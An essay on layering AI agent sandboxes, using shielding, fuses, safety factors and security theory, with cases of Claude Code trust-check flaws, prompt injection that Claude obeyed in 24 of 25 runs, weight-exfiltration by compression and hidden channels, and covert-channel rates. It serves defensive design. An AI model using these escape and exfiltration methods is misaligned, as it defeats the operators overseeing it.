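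Fuses and circuit breakers have an ordering rule for a different purpose. If a lamp short-circuits, the breaker for its circuit should open before the main breaker, so that the rest of the building keeps its power. Electricians call this selective coordination. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Coordination of Overcurrent Protective Devices (OCPDs)* gives the example of emergency lighting in a high-rise, which should stay on when another circuit fails. Eaton's *NEC Mandated Selective Coordination* (2009) lists where the US electrical code requires it, including elevators, healthcare facilities and emergency systems.

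### Four rules and where they come from

These examples suggest four rules for ordering layers:

1. Design each layer for what the previous one passes, as with the concrete behind the iron.
2. Place an absorber after any layer that creates a secondary hazard, as with the lead outside the plastic.
3. Take the bulk of the load first, in a layer strong enough for it, as a coordinated arrester does.
4. Make the cheapest part fail first and visibly, as with a fuse on a single circuit.

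The engineering sources do not mention AI agents, and Anthropic does not compare its sandboxes to radiation shields or fuses. The four rules and their use for software are therefore inferences by analogy. The software evidence below comes from real products, and in a few places Anthropic or another source states a rule about order directly.

### Checks made too early or too late

Ordering security checks is much like designing a layer for what the previous one lets through, and Anthropic describes two opposite mistakes.

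Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers and others reported flaws to Anthropic, including three that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before asking about trust. Settings can include commands that run automatically, so whoever wrote the project could run a command on the user's machine before the user saw the prompt. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before reading the project's settings.

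Asking users whether they trust a project before opening it does little good if the project can influence the trust check. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a later flaw in which Claude Code's trust check relied on a file from the project without verifying its contents. A malicious project could use that file to be treated as a folder the user had already trusted, so the prompt never appeared. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

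The opposite mistake involves symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If a program checks that a path lies inside a permitted folder and then opens it, the operating system may follow a link out of the folder. Anthropic warns that software must resolve links before it checks paths, although it does not report an incident of this kind. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs software weaknesses, covers the general error in *Incorrect Behavior Order*. A product that validates an input before converting it to its standard form can miss anything that becomes invalid during the conversion.

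A check should come after every step that determines what the program will act on, and before the program acts. "Check first" is too simple a rule, because the check came too late in the settings case, after processing, but comes too early in the link case, before some of the processing. Working out where a link leads is safe enough to do before the check because it only establishes the target. Running a command from a settings file is already an action, so it should wait until after the check. The result of the check must also still be valid when the program opens the file, since another program could change the link in between.

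The right outer material for a neutron shield also depends on what the earlier layer produces. If it is chosen for the neutrons leaving the beam rather than those leaving the iron, it protects against the wrong energies. Similarly, a path check that ignores links protects against the wrong file. MITRE and Anthropic state the software rule, but the comparison with neutron shields is an inference.

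### Proxies, logs and monitors as secondary hazards

A proxy is a program that passes network traffic between a sandbox and the outside. It can inspect requests and hold passwords so that they never enter the sandbox. Docker's *Architecture*, which documents the company's own sandboxes, describes a proxy on the host that adds login credentials to the agent's requests. This removes the hazard of keeping credentials in the sandbox but creates a smaller one, because the proxy now handles both untrusted traffic and valuable secrets. An agent that took over the proxy would gain more than it could have found in the sandbox.

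Custom-built proxies deserve particular suspicion. Anthropic reports that the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and container software in its products held up, while its own allowlist proxy failed. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks that the standard tools had already survived. This evidence is limited because it comes from one company, and testers may have looked harder at the new parts.

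Records of an attack can also become dangerous. After a successful internal test of malicious instructions, Anthropic staff shared the text in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string, a distinctive marker that would reveal whether any agent had picked up the text. The marker would not stop an agent from following the instructions. An absorber here would be a store that no agent can read, or a step that removes the harmful text before it enters ordinary logs.

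Another kind of filter can make malicious text more persuasive. Some systems have one agent read untrusted pages and pass a summary to a second agent, which never sees the original. Anthropic notes that this isolates the second agent from raw text but gives attackers a new way in if the second agent trusts the summary more because it came from another agent. Like a lead sheet in front of a beta source, the first agent stops most of the original hazard but emits a different one. The second agent therefore needs its own limits, set on the assumption that some summaries will be malicious.

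A barrier can also create a hazard by hiding what happens behind it. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The virtual machine (VM) that confined the agent also kept the monitoring software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but concedes that they don't replace live monitoring. Putting a full monitor inside the VM would let customers observe the agent live, but the agent could then attack the monitor.

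### Which layer takes the load

For a sandbox, load can mean the number of doubtful actions each layer has to handle. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Like the overloaded suppressor, the user had the least capacity of any layer and had to handle every request. Anthropic later added a sandbox that allowed changes within the project and blocked the network by default. The sandbox then settled most cases, and permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining prompts more carefully.

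The surge tests also suggest caution about adding layers later. If a company installed an extra tool that asked for approval of every command, the user would again have to review nearly all of them, however good the sandbox was. Like the cheap low-voltage suppressor, the extra tool would act before the stronger layer could.

The model's training is another layer, and it acts before the sandbox because an action the model never attempts cannot reach the boundary. In ordinary prompt-injection tests, training stops almost all attacks. But in Anthropic's internal exercise, when an employee was tricked into pasting malicious instructions, Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs because they appeared to be the user's own wishes. The tests differ, so their failure rates aren't comparable, but as with the short and long surges, a layer that handles most of one kind of load may handle almost none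 of another.

Anthropic advises companies to design the containment first and steer the model's behavior second. This is the order of design, and the sandbox is still the last layer that a harmful action reaches. Unlike the surge protector's rule, this approach requires the boundary to be strong enough to stop all harmful actions, even though a designer may expect training to prevent most of them in normal use.

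### Losing the cheap part first

A blown fuse is cheap to replace and easy to notice because the lights go out. The nearest software equivalent is a credential that covers one session. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the VM a limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. If an attacker steals the token, the user loses the session but keeps the account. A company could apply the same idea to the sandbox by shutting down one agent's VM at the first sign of trouble, before it has to disconnect the whole network.

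Cowork's first version broke this rule. The agent loop, the program that sends requests to the model and carries out its choices, ran inside the VM, so any failure during VM startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. If the VM failed, the agent could still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic gave reliability as its reason. The comparison with selective coordination, which keeps a fault on one circuit from cutting power to the whole building, is an inference.

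Software is weakest at making its failures visible. Anthropic observes that when malicious text has steered an agent into sending out data by a permitted route, the log records only a successful, authorized request. A filter that crashes may even let all traffic through, whereas a blown fuse cuts the current. Designers can make a crashed filter block everything, though this also stops useful work, and they can plant canaries to make a silent failure noticeable.

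### Enforcement inside and outside the box

The boundary between the VM and the host matters most for ordering software layers, and Cowork's agent loop crossed it when it moved to the host. Rules inside a VM can fail together if the agent takes control of the VM's kernel, just as the container layers could because they all depended on the host's kernel.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. The guest kernel, which is the kernel inside the VM, enforces four of them. Anthropic deliberately kept these four minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the protection. The other two operate outside the guest kernel. All six may help against a confused agent, but only the outer two would still work against an agent that gained full control of the guest kernel.

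An outer layer's security depends on more than its position. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. Malicious text or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork's original design avoided this because no component could grant an exception. The enforcing component should therefore be outside the agent's control and should not accept instructions from it. Security theorists use the term "reference monitor" for a check that nothing can bypass or alter.

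Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the VM had minimal effect on security, because the VM still controls which files and network connections any code run by the agent can use. That is a fair defense for code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* adds that the agent's own file reads and writes, its web fetches and some plug-in tools now run on the host, where a permission system in the application controls them. For those actions, the hypervisor no longer separates the agent from the user's machine, and safety depends on the application's code.

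Anthropic later placed one safeguard inside the VM. To stop data from leaving through the company's own permitted service, it added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying that VM's session token. The origin of a request can be checked only inside the VM, because to Anthropic's servers a Cowork request looks like any other customer's. But an agent with full control of the VM could presumably interfere with the proxy, a weakness that Docker's host-side proxy avoids. A designer can combine the better information inside the VM with the better protection outside it by checking a request's origin inside and its destination outside.

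### Going round a layer

Unlike radiation, an agent does not have to cross every layer between the source and the outside in a fixed order. If it sends data through a permitted web service, it never has to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic also lists attacks on the agent's runtime, its orchestration layer and its proxy, all of which can start from outside. An attacker who takes over the account that manages the sandboxes defeats the outermost layer first.

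There are hints of the same problem in the engineering examples. Fermilab recommends overlapping concrete blocks because neutrons otherwise stream through the cracks between them, and it lists the lack of cracks as an advantage of plain earth. Surges can start inside a building, in which case the arrester at the entrance is not the first device they reach. But neutrons and surges don't look for these routes, so a builder can measure what leaks through a crack and expect the leak to stay the same, whereas an agent that finds a gap may send everything through it.

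A forum post from around 2017, *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*, draws a further contrast with nuclear safety. It claims that the first level, alignment, offers by far the most protection, because a self-improving AI would grow stronger after breaking through each level. A neutron that gets through a shield, however, has usually lost energy. The post's probabilities for each level are personal estimates, and its claim is about self-improving AI. Present-day agents can still show a milder form of the effect, since an agent that gets past one barrier may find passwords that open the next.

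The four ordering rules therefore apply to one route at a time. For the coding agent that needs packages, a designer would trace separate routes through the file system, the package registry, the host's tools and the account that manages the sandbox. Each route has its own sequence of layers, and a layer that comes first on one route may be missing from another.

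## Safety margins and whether software has them

Tracing the routes out of a sandbox shows where its layers belong, but not how strong each layer should be. Structural engineers usually decide how strong to make a structure with a safety factor, its strength divided by its expected load. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice. In some fields the margin is a difference instead of a ratio, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

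Builders have probably always added spare strength, but numerical safety factors date only from the 19th century. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* mentions similar rules outside engineering, such as the three-second gap that drivers keep behind the car in front and the number by which toxicologists divide a result from mice before applying it to people.

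Each safety factor guards against one way of failing, so a steel part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Hansson lists five things a factor is meant to cover:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the part fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
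5. human error, for example in the design

The first two are variation, which engineers can often measure, and the other three are ignorance and mistakes. Wear also uses up the safety margin. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, names fatigue, corrosion and repeated freezing as typical causes, and notes that a failure probability is almost meaningless without a time period.

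### From a safety factor to a failure probability

A safety factor doesn't give the probability of failure, because that also depends on how much the strength and the load vary. The reliability index, β, takes both into account. UBC's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), from the University of British Columbia, credits it to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

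Here μR is the average strength, μS is the average load, and σR and σS are their standard deviations, which measure how much each typically varies from its average. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) explains β as the number of standard deviations between the average gap and the point of failure. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

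Suppose a beam has an average strength of 200 and an average load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20. Then β = 100 / √800, or about 3.5, and the beam fails with a probability of about 2 in 10,000. If the average load rises by half, to 150, β falls to about 1.8 and the probability of failure rises nearly 200-fold, to about 4 in 100.

| Average strength | Average load | Standard deviation of each | Safety factor | β | Probability of failure |
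|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 150 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 4 in 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 2 | 1.8 | 4 in 100 |

The last row has the same safety factor as the first, but doubling the variation raises the failure probability as much as the heavier load does. The failure probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. With the numbers in the first row, a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards high values, gives a failure probability of about 7 in 10,000, more than three times the figure in that row. The choice of distribution makes little difference near the average but a large one at the extremes, where failures happen. Hansson notes that engineers often lack the data to tell such distributions apart.

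According to Vrouwenvelder, the European building code sets a standard target of 3.8 for the reliability index β over a 50-year life, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 4.3 where a collapse would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be minor. Engineers can also update β after an inspection. In one of Vrouwenvelder's examples, an engineer measures a crack in a steel structure after ten years. β rises at first because the measurement removes some uncertainty, but later falls below the original forecast because the result was worse than expected.

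### Margins against the unknown

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sort 24 safety principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. They argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes these methods easier to understand. Risk means the probabilities are known, as in roulette, while uncertainty means they are unknown or too imprecise to use, and that some possible outcomes may be unknown as well.

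Safety factors protect against both. Hansson observes that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own possible errors, whereas extra steel helps even if the designer has made a mistake. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

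Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. Probability analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers to which no meaningful probability can be assigned.

A sandbox designer worries mostly about dangers of that second kind, such as a kernel flaw that nobody has reported or an escape route that nobody has considered. A margin against unknown dangers would therefore be especially valuable in software, but it is hard to find an equivalent of thicker steel. Extra steel protects a beam against many unknown weaknesses at once because most of them still need force to break the beam, whereas a sandbox escape may need no force.

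### What strength means for a sandbox

A beam that breaks at a load of 200 will hold at 150. A sandbox with a flaw may contain a million ordinary programs and then fail completely against the first one that uses the flaw. Once someone publishes the method, people with much less skill can use it, even though the sandbox's code hasn't changed.

The reliability index also assumes that load and strength are independent, which fails when an attacker studies the barrier before choosing the attack. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism and terrorism among the hazards that structural engineers can foresee, but leaves them out of the analysis. He explains that deliberate actions are extremely difficult to model because the people behind them usually aim to apply a load greater than the strength.

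Security engineers often design for a design basis threat, the worst attack that a system must withstand, rather than an expected load. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI and distinguish resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to threats beyond it. Resilience to threats beyond the design basis is harder to achieve, and measures that improve it, such as more varied equipment, can make a system more expensive and worse suited to the threats its designers expected.

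Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) similarly defines strength by class of attacker. The standard it describes aims to protect models from theft by attackers including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and most insiders. It excludes state programs that target the company specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. This list identifies which attackers should fail, but not by what margin. A safety factor needs a scale to measure that margin, and there are at least four candidates.

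**Attacker time** is the number of hours that skilled people need to get through a barrier. It has the right form for a safety margin, since more hours mean a stronger barrier. But a flaw that took one team 400 hours to find might have taken a better team 40, and the next attacker may need only five minutes to use it. Anthropic's standard for testing its safeguards against misuse deliberately leaves the number of hours open, and says that a sensible pass mark depends partly on how good the monitoring is and how quickly the company can respond. A barrier that delays attackers for an hour is much more useful if someone is likely to notice and stop them within that hour.

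An attacker's **computing budget** works very well as a measure of safety margin for encryption. If an attacker can make 2⁸⁰ guesses at a 128-bit key, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times as many possible keys as guesses, and each additional bit doubles that ratio. This is a true safety factor against guessing, but it doesn't help if the attacker finds the key in a readable file. A sandbox has no equivalent of key length that a designer can increase to get a larger margin.

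**The cost of an unknown flaw** is the price of a working escape method that nobody has published. It can be compared directly with the value of what the sandbox protects. If an escape costs $1 million, nobody has much reason to use one to steal code worth $10,000. However, the buyer can use the same flaw against every company with that type of sandbox, which spreads the cost. The price also collapses when the flaw becomes public, and it doesn't account for cheaper routes, such as an error in an allowlist, which may cost an attacker nothing.

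**The number of attempts withstood** is the easiest to count, but repeating a failed attack provides little new information because software usually responds the same way to the same conditions. Attackers who learn from each failure are also a harder test than attackers who don't, so a count means little without a description of the attackers.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in an estimate of its safety. A sandbox that has withstood 10,000 attacks might be excellent, or the attacks might all have missed the same hole. Some measures avoid this problem by tracking effort instead. Under its security standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%. That share is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what the barrier can withstand.

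### Why model weights are the best case

Time is the most useful of these units when the defender can estimate the minimum time an attack would take, whatever the attacker's skill. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, nearly meets this condition because the weights form a very large file and a network connection can carry only so much data per second. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

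If a company limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte file takes a million seconds to leave, or about 11.6 days. An attacker who has defeated the sandbox, stolen the passwords and taken over the server still has to wait, provided the limit is enforced somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the wait to 2.9 days. The company could restore the original wait by cutting the limit to 250 kilobytes per second, much as an engineer adds steel when the expected load increases.

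Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls, and it did not publish the rate. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that thieves who had compromised much of its other security would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also said the work had made it learn how data leaves its systems, which helped with detection. It mentioned keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection as a possible later step.

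The delay protects the weights only if someone detects the theft in time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model detection with a fixed daily probability p. A theft that takes T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table applies their formula to the 1-terabyte file.

| Compression | Time at 1 MB per second | Success if p is 20% | Success if p is 0.1% |
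|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 days | 8% | 99% |
| 4 times | 2.9 days | 52% | 99.7% |
| 16 times | 0.7 days | 85% | 99.9% |

The limit stops most thefts of the uncompressed file if the daily chance of detection is 20%, but hardly any if it is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume. They accept that the chance of detection might rise if the attacker became more active, but their model ignores this. A company that wants a safety margin should therefore estimate how long detection takes and set the limit so that the theft would take several times longer.

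The limit can't fall below what customers need. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives only text needs about 240,000 bits a day, while one who also receives images, voice and video needs over 9 billion. They suggest separating the servers that hold the main model's weights from those that send out images and sound, so that the connection to the weights could stay low-bandwidth.

### How far compression and output checks move the margin

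Developers already compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief could go much further, because a stolen model doesn't have to work well immediately and the thief can repair some of the damage with further training. They claim that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would shorten some thefts from months to days.

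The evidence is much stronger for small models. The researchers reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call sixteenfold compression, although it is closer to fourteenfold. After further training, its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost far more, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although it received only a twentieth as much further training. The highest compression ratios come from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers did not fully test whether that model still worked.

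These results show that a model's file size is a poor guide to how much data a thief has to move, though they don't establish that a thief could shrink a leading model a hundredfold. A cautious designer would cover this uncertainty with a safety factor, assuming more compression than anyone has yet demonstrated.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but they found a way to undo much of the rearrangement. They preferred a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was taken. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal, and it can help only after the theft.

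Another approach is to check the model's normal responses, where an attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that looks for these hidden messages. By its estimate, this would slow a theft more than 180-fold, from two days to over a year. The check only detects hidden messages, though a company could hold back responses that fail it. The system's developers say it can't protect weights on its own.

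*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes an alarm for weight exfiltration that can run after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, the alarm quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a model's output. Some attackers who knew the seed escaped detection for 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of one).

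At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. The researchers also conclude that such rates could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but don't protect small secrets. A simple bandwidth limit protects small secrets even less, since a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second can carry the key in about 32 microseconds.

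The margin therefore depends on the size of the data being protected. The coding agent from the first section may handle a few passwords and perhaps 100 megabytes of private code. At 1 megabyte per second, it could send out all the code in under two minutes. For that agent, keeping the passwords out of the sandbox does more good than slowing the connection.

### Buffers in safety policies

AI developers have also written margins into their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. A policy can require action before a model reaches a threshold, because a developer that waited until then might already have released the model with weak protection.

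Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a May 2025 company post, describes such a buffer. The policy at that time required stronger protections for a model if it had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution without determining whether the model had reached the threshold.

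The rule resembles a safety factor because it allows for uncertainty as well as measured ability. Unlike a safety factor, "sufficiently far below" is not a number. Anthropic also says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. In the reliability index, this means the average load and the uncertainty about it rise together, which reduces the margin faster than either would alone.

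A buffer also depends on tests that might miss an ability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety arguments that rest on a developer having found no problem at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of careful decisions throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. On that view, distance from a threshold justifies some confidence but can't replace safeguards built in earlier.

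The developer's response when the buffer runs out matters as much as the buffer's width. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the required safety standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A buffer still gives a developer time to strengthen its barriers, but it gives less time if the next models improve quickly.

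## What security theory can prove about a sandbox

A company that can't measure a sandbox's margin might look for a proof that the sandbox holds. Computer scientists took up this problem around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Until then, the Air Force had mostly put one barrier around a machine and all its users, and cleared every user for the most secret data inside. This arrangement doesn't stop a malicious user who has permission to log in and run programs.

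To protect a machine from programs run inside it, the expert panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building the defense into whatever controls how programs run. An AI agent poses the same problem because its owner wants it to run programs inside the machine.

### The reference monitor

The panel's central idea is the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each program and a column for each thing it might use. In the row for the coding agent that needs packages, the cell for the project folder would contain "read" and "write", and the cell for the login keys would be empty.

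A mechanism that does this job must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. Anderson adds that if the system skips the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor, which handled users' input and output, mostly ran with that check suspended. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism would have solved this in theory, but the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyze. Testers had also broken into the system several times. The Linux kernel is far too large by the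 same standard, which is the main theoretical objection to any sandbox that relies on it.

Testing can't replace this kind of analysis. Every team of hired attackers Anderson knew of had broken into its target. If a team did fail, he wrote, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

Pirch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They treat the language model as the untrusted user and the program around it as the kernel that should check its requests. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The file check was therefore not tamper-proof, because an attacker who took over the text-processing code could interfere with it.

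Even a perfect reference monitor relies on things outside it. Anderson lists correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. He also warns that someone could plant a hidden way in while building the system, so the tools that produce the security software need protection too.

### Principles for systems nobody can prove safe

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained why security is so difficult to prove. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative goal, so a proof must show that the designer anticipated every possible threat. They observed that nobody knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws, and they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. Three of these are especially relevant to sandboxes.

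Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access needed for the job. It limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it, which makes omissions easier to notice. If someone leaves a necessary site off an allowlist, the agent's work stops and a user complains. A dangerous site missing from a blocklist goes unnoticed because ordinary work never touches it. An allowlist loses this advantage when an entry is too broad, since that mistake also goes unnoticed.

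Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Claude Code broke this rule when it ran commands from a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise being suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the later Claude Code flaw, a malicious project could exploit such a remembered result by passing for a folder the user had already trusted.

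*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Purdue University and IBM, proposes a design for agents based on these principles. One long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data, and a temporary agent is created for each task. A filter decides which data the temporary agent receives, and a firewall checks its messages to outside services. In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note telling the agent to pay an attacker $500. The temporary agent may read the note, but it holds little that an attacker could take, and it disappears when the task ends.

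The filter would have difficulty meeting Anderson's third requirement because its rules are prompts that the system refines by trial and error, and nobody knows how to analyze a language model's response to a prompt completely. The firewall comes closer because it applies fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the user's own agent is benign, so their design addresses outside attackers but not a model that misbehaves on its own.

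Saltzer and Schroeder also considered measuring a barrier's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to get past it. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which is enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal but not a computer that tries a million per second. The work factor is useful only where an attacker has to guess, as with passwords or encryption keys. It gives no reliable estimate of how long it would take to find a programming error.

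### Channels that were never meant to carry data

A program can leak data without breaking any access rule. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program could pass the data to its owner by saving it in a file that the owner can read, or by encoding a few bits of it in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read a message in the changes of speed.

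Lampson sorts these leaks into storage channels, such as the file; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Later writers also call storage channels covert channels. *Information hiding* is the modern term for hiding a message inside permitted output.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson considers this impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He instead lets a confined program call other programs, as long as each one is either trusted by the customer or confined too.

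This rule applies to the package registry in the coding example. If the company lets its agent contact an internal mirror, it must either trust the mirror not to pass anything on or confine the mirror as well. A mirror that fetches packages from the internet at the agent's request is not confined, so the company must trust its code. Transitive reach results when a designer applies Lampson's rule to the agent but forgets the service it calls.

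Lampson also gives a rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces the customer's choices, for example by slowing the program to a fixed pace. For the bill, the program's owner publishes a pricing formula and the customer calculates the amount. Lampson accepts that enforcement may take substantial computing resources, and suggests limiting the channels' capacity instead if the customer can tolerate some leakage.

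### How much a channel can carry

Suppose a sandboxed agent shares a disk with a program outside. Once a second, the agent either fills the remaining space or leaves some free, and the outside program checks which. It learns one bit per second. The company then adds random disk activity, so that the outside program misreads a fraction p of the signals. In information theory, the capacity of this channel, in bits per signal, is:

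C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures how much uncertainty the noise adds. The table shows how the noise affects the theft of a 256-bit encryption key, assuming the sender encodes the message about as efficiently as theory allows.

| Signals misread | Capacity (bits per second) | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.3 minutes |
| 11% | 0.5 | 8.5 minutes |
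| 40% | 0.029 | 2.4 hours |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 10 days |

The capacity reaches zero only when exactly half the signals are wrong, because then the outside program can do no better than guess. Lampson made the same point about system load. If the program has any effect on the system, however small, a suitable code can use it to get data through. The rate still matters a lot for large files. Even with no noise, sending 100 megabytes of private code through this channel would take about 25 years.

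Slowing the signals down is the other way to narrow a channel. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives a simple formula for the highest rate of a noiseless channel:

rate = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time to set a signal, Tr is the average time to read it and prepare for the next, and Tcs is the time to switch between the two programs. In one example, two programs communicate by filling and emptying the kernel's table of files in use. Setting a signal takes 3.05 milliseconds, reading it takes 12.1 milliseconds, and the two switches take 6 milliseconds in total, so the channel carries about 47 bits per second. Reducing that to one bit per second would require nearly a second of extra delay per bit.

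A delay of that length on every file operation would make the computer useless. Gligor recommends adding the delay only when the system reports that the table is full. The channel depends on that report, but normal work rarely triggers it, so the delay barely slows ordinary users. "Fuzzy time", which makes the system clock slightly random, slowed one computer by 5–6%.

Closing a channel completely usually means ending the sharing that creates it. The operating system could give each program a fixed part of the memory, but then some memory would go unused while other programs ran short. Programs can't have separate parts of a shared hardware connection, so they would have to take turns, which can leave processors idle. To avoid this waste, designers usually reduce how much information a channel can carry and accept the remaining leak. Renting separate hardware for each sandbox removes many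 of these channels but costs more.

The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers include guidance on how fast a covert channel can acceptably be. That chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, calls a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, and asks for the ability to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

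Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that these limits have become outdated. Some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable, while a channel of one bit per second can leak a 512-bit key in under nine minutes. Gligor notes that a log of a channel's use can't show what leaked if the sender encrypted it, and often can't distinguish a leak from innocent activity.

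Covert channels are also awkward to use. The sender has to find the valuable data and leak it slowly, and a cooperating program has to run outside the sandbox to receive it. An agent with permitted internet access can send data out much faster. Covert channels therefore matter most for a sandbox whose ordinary routes out are closed, particularly if it holds small secrets.

### What a verified kernel guarantees

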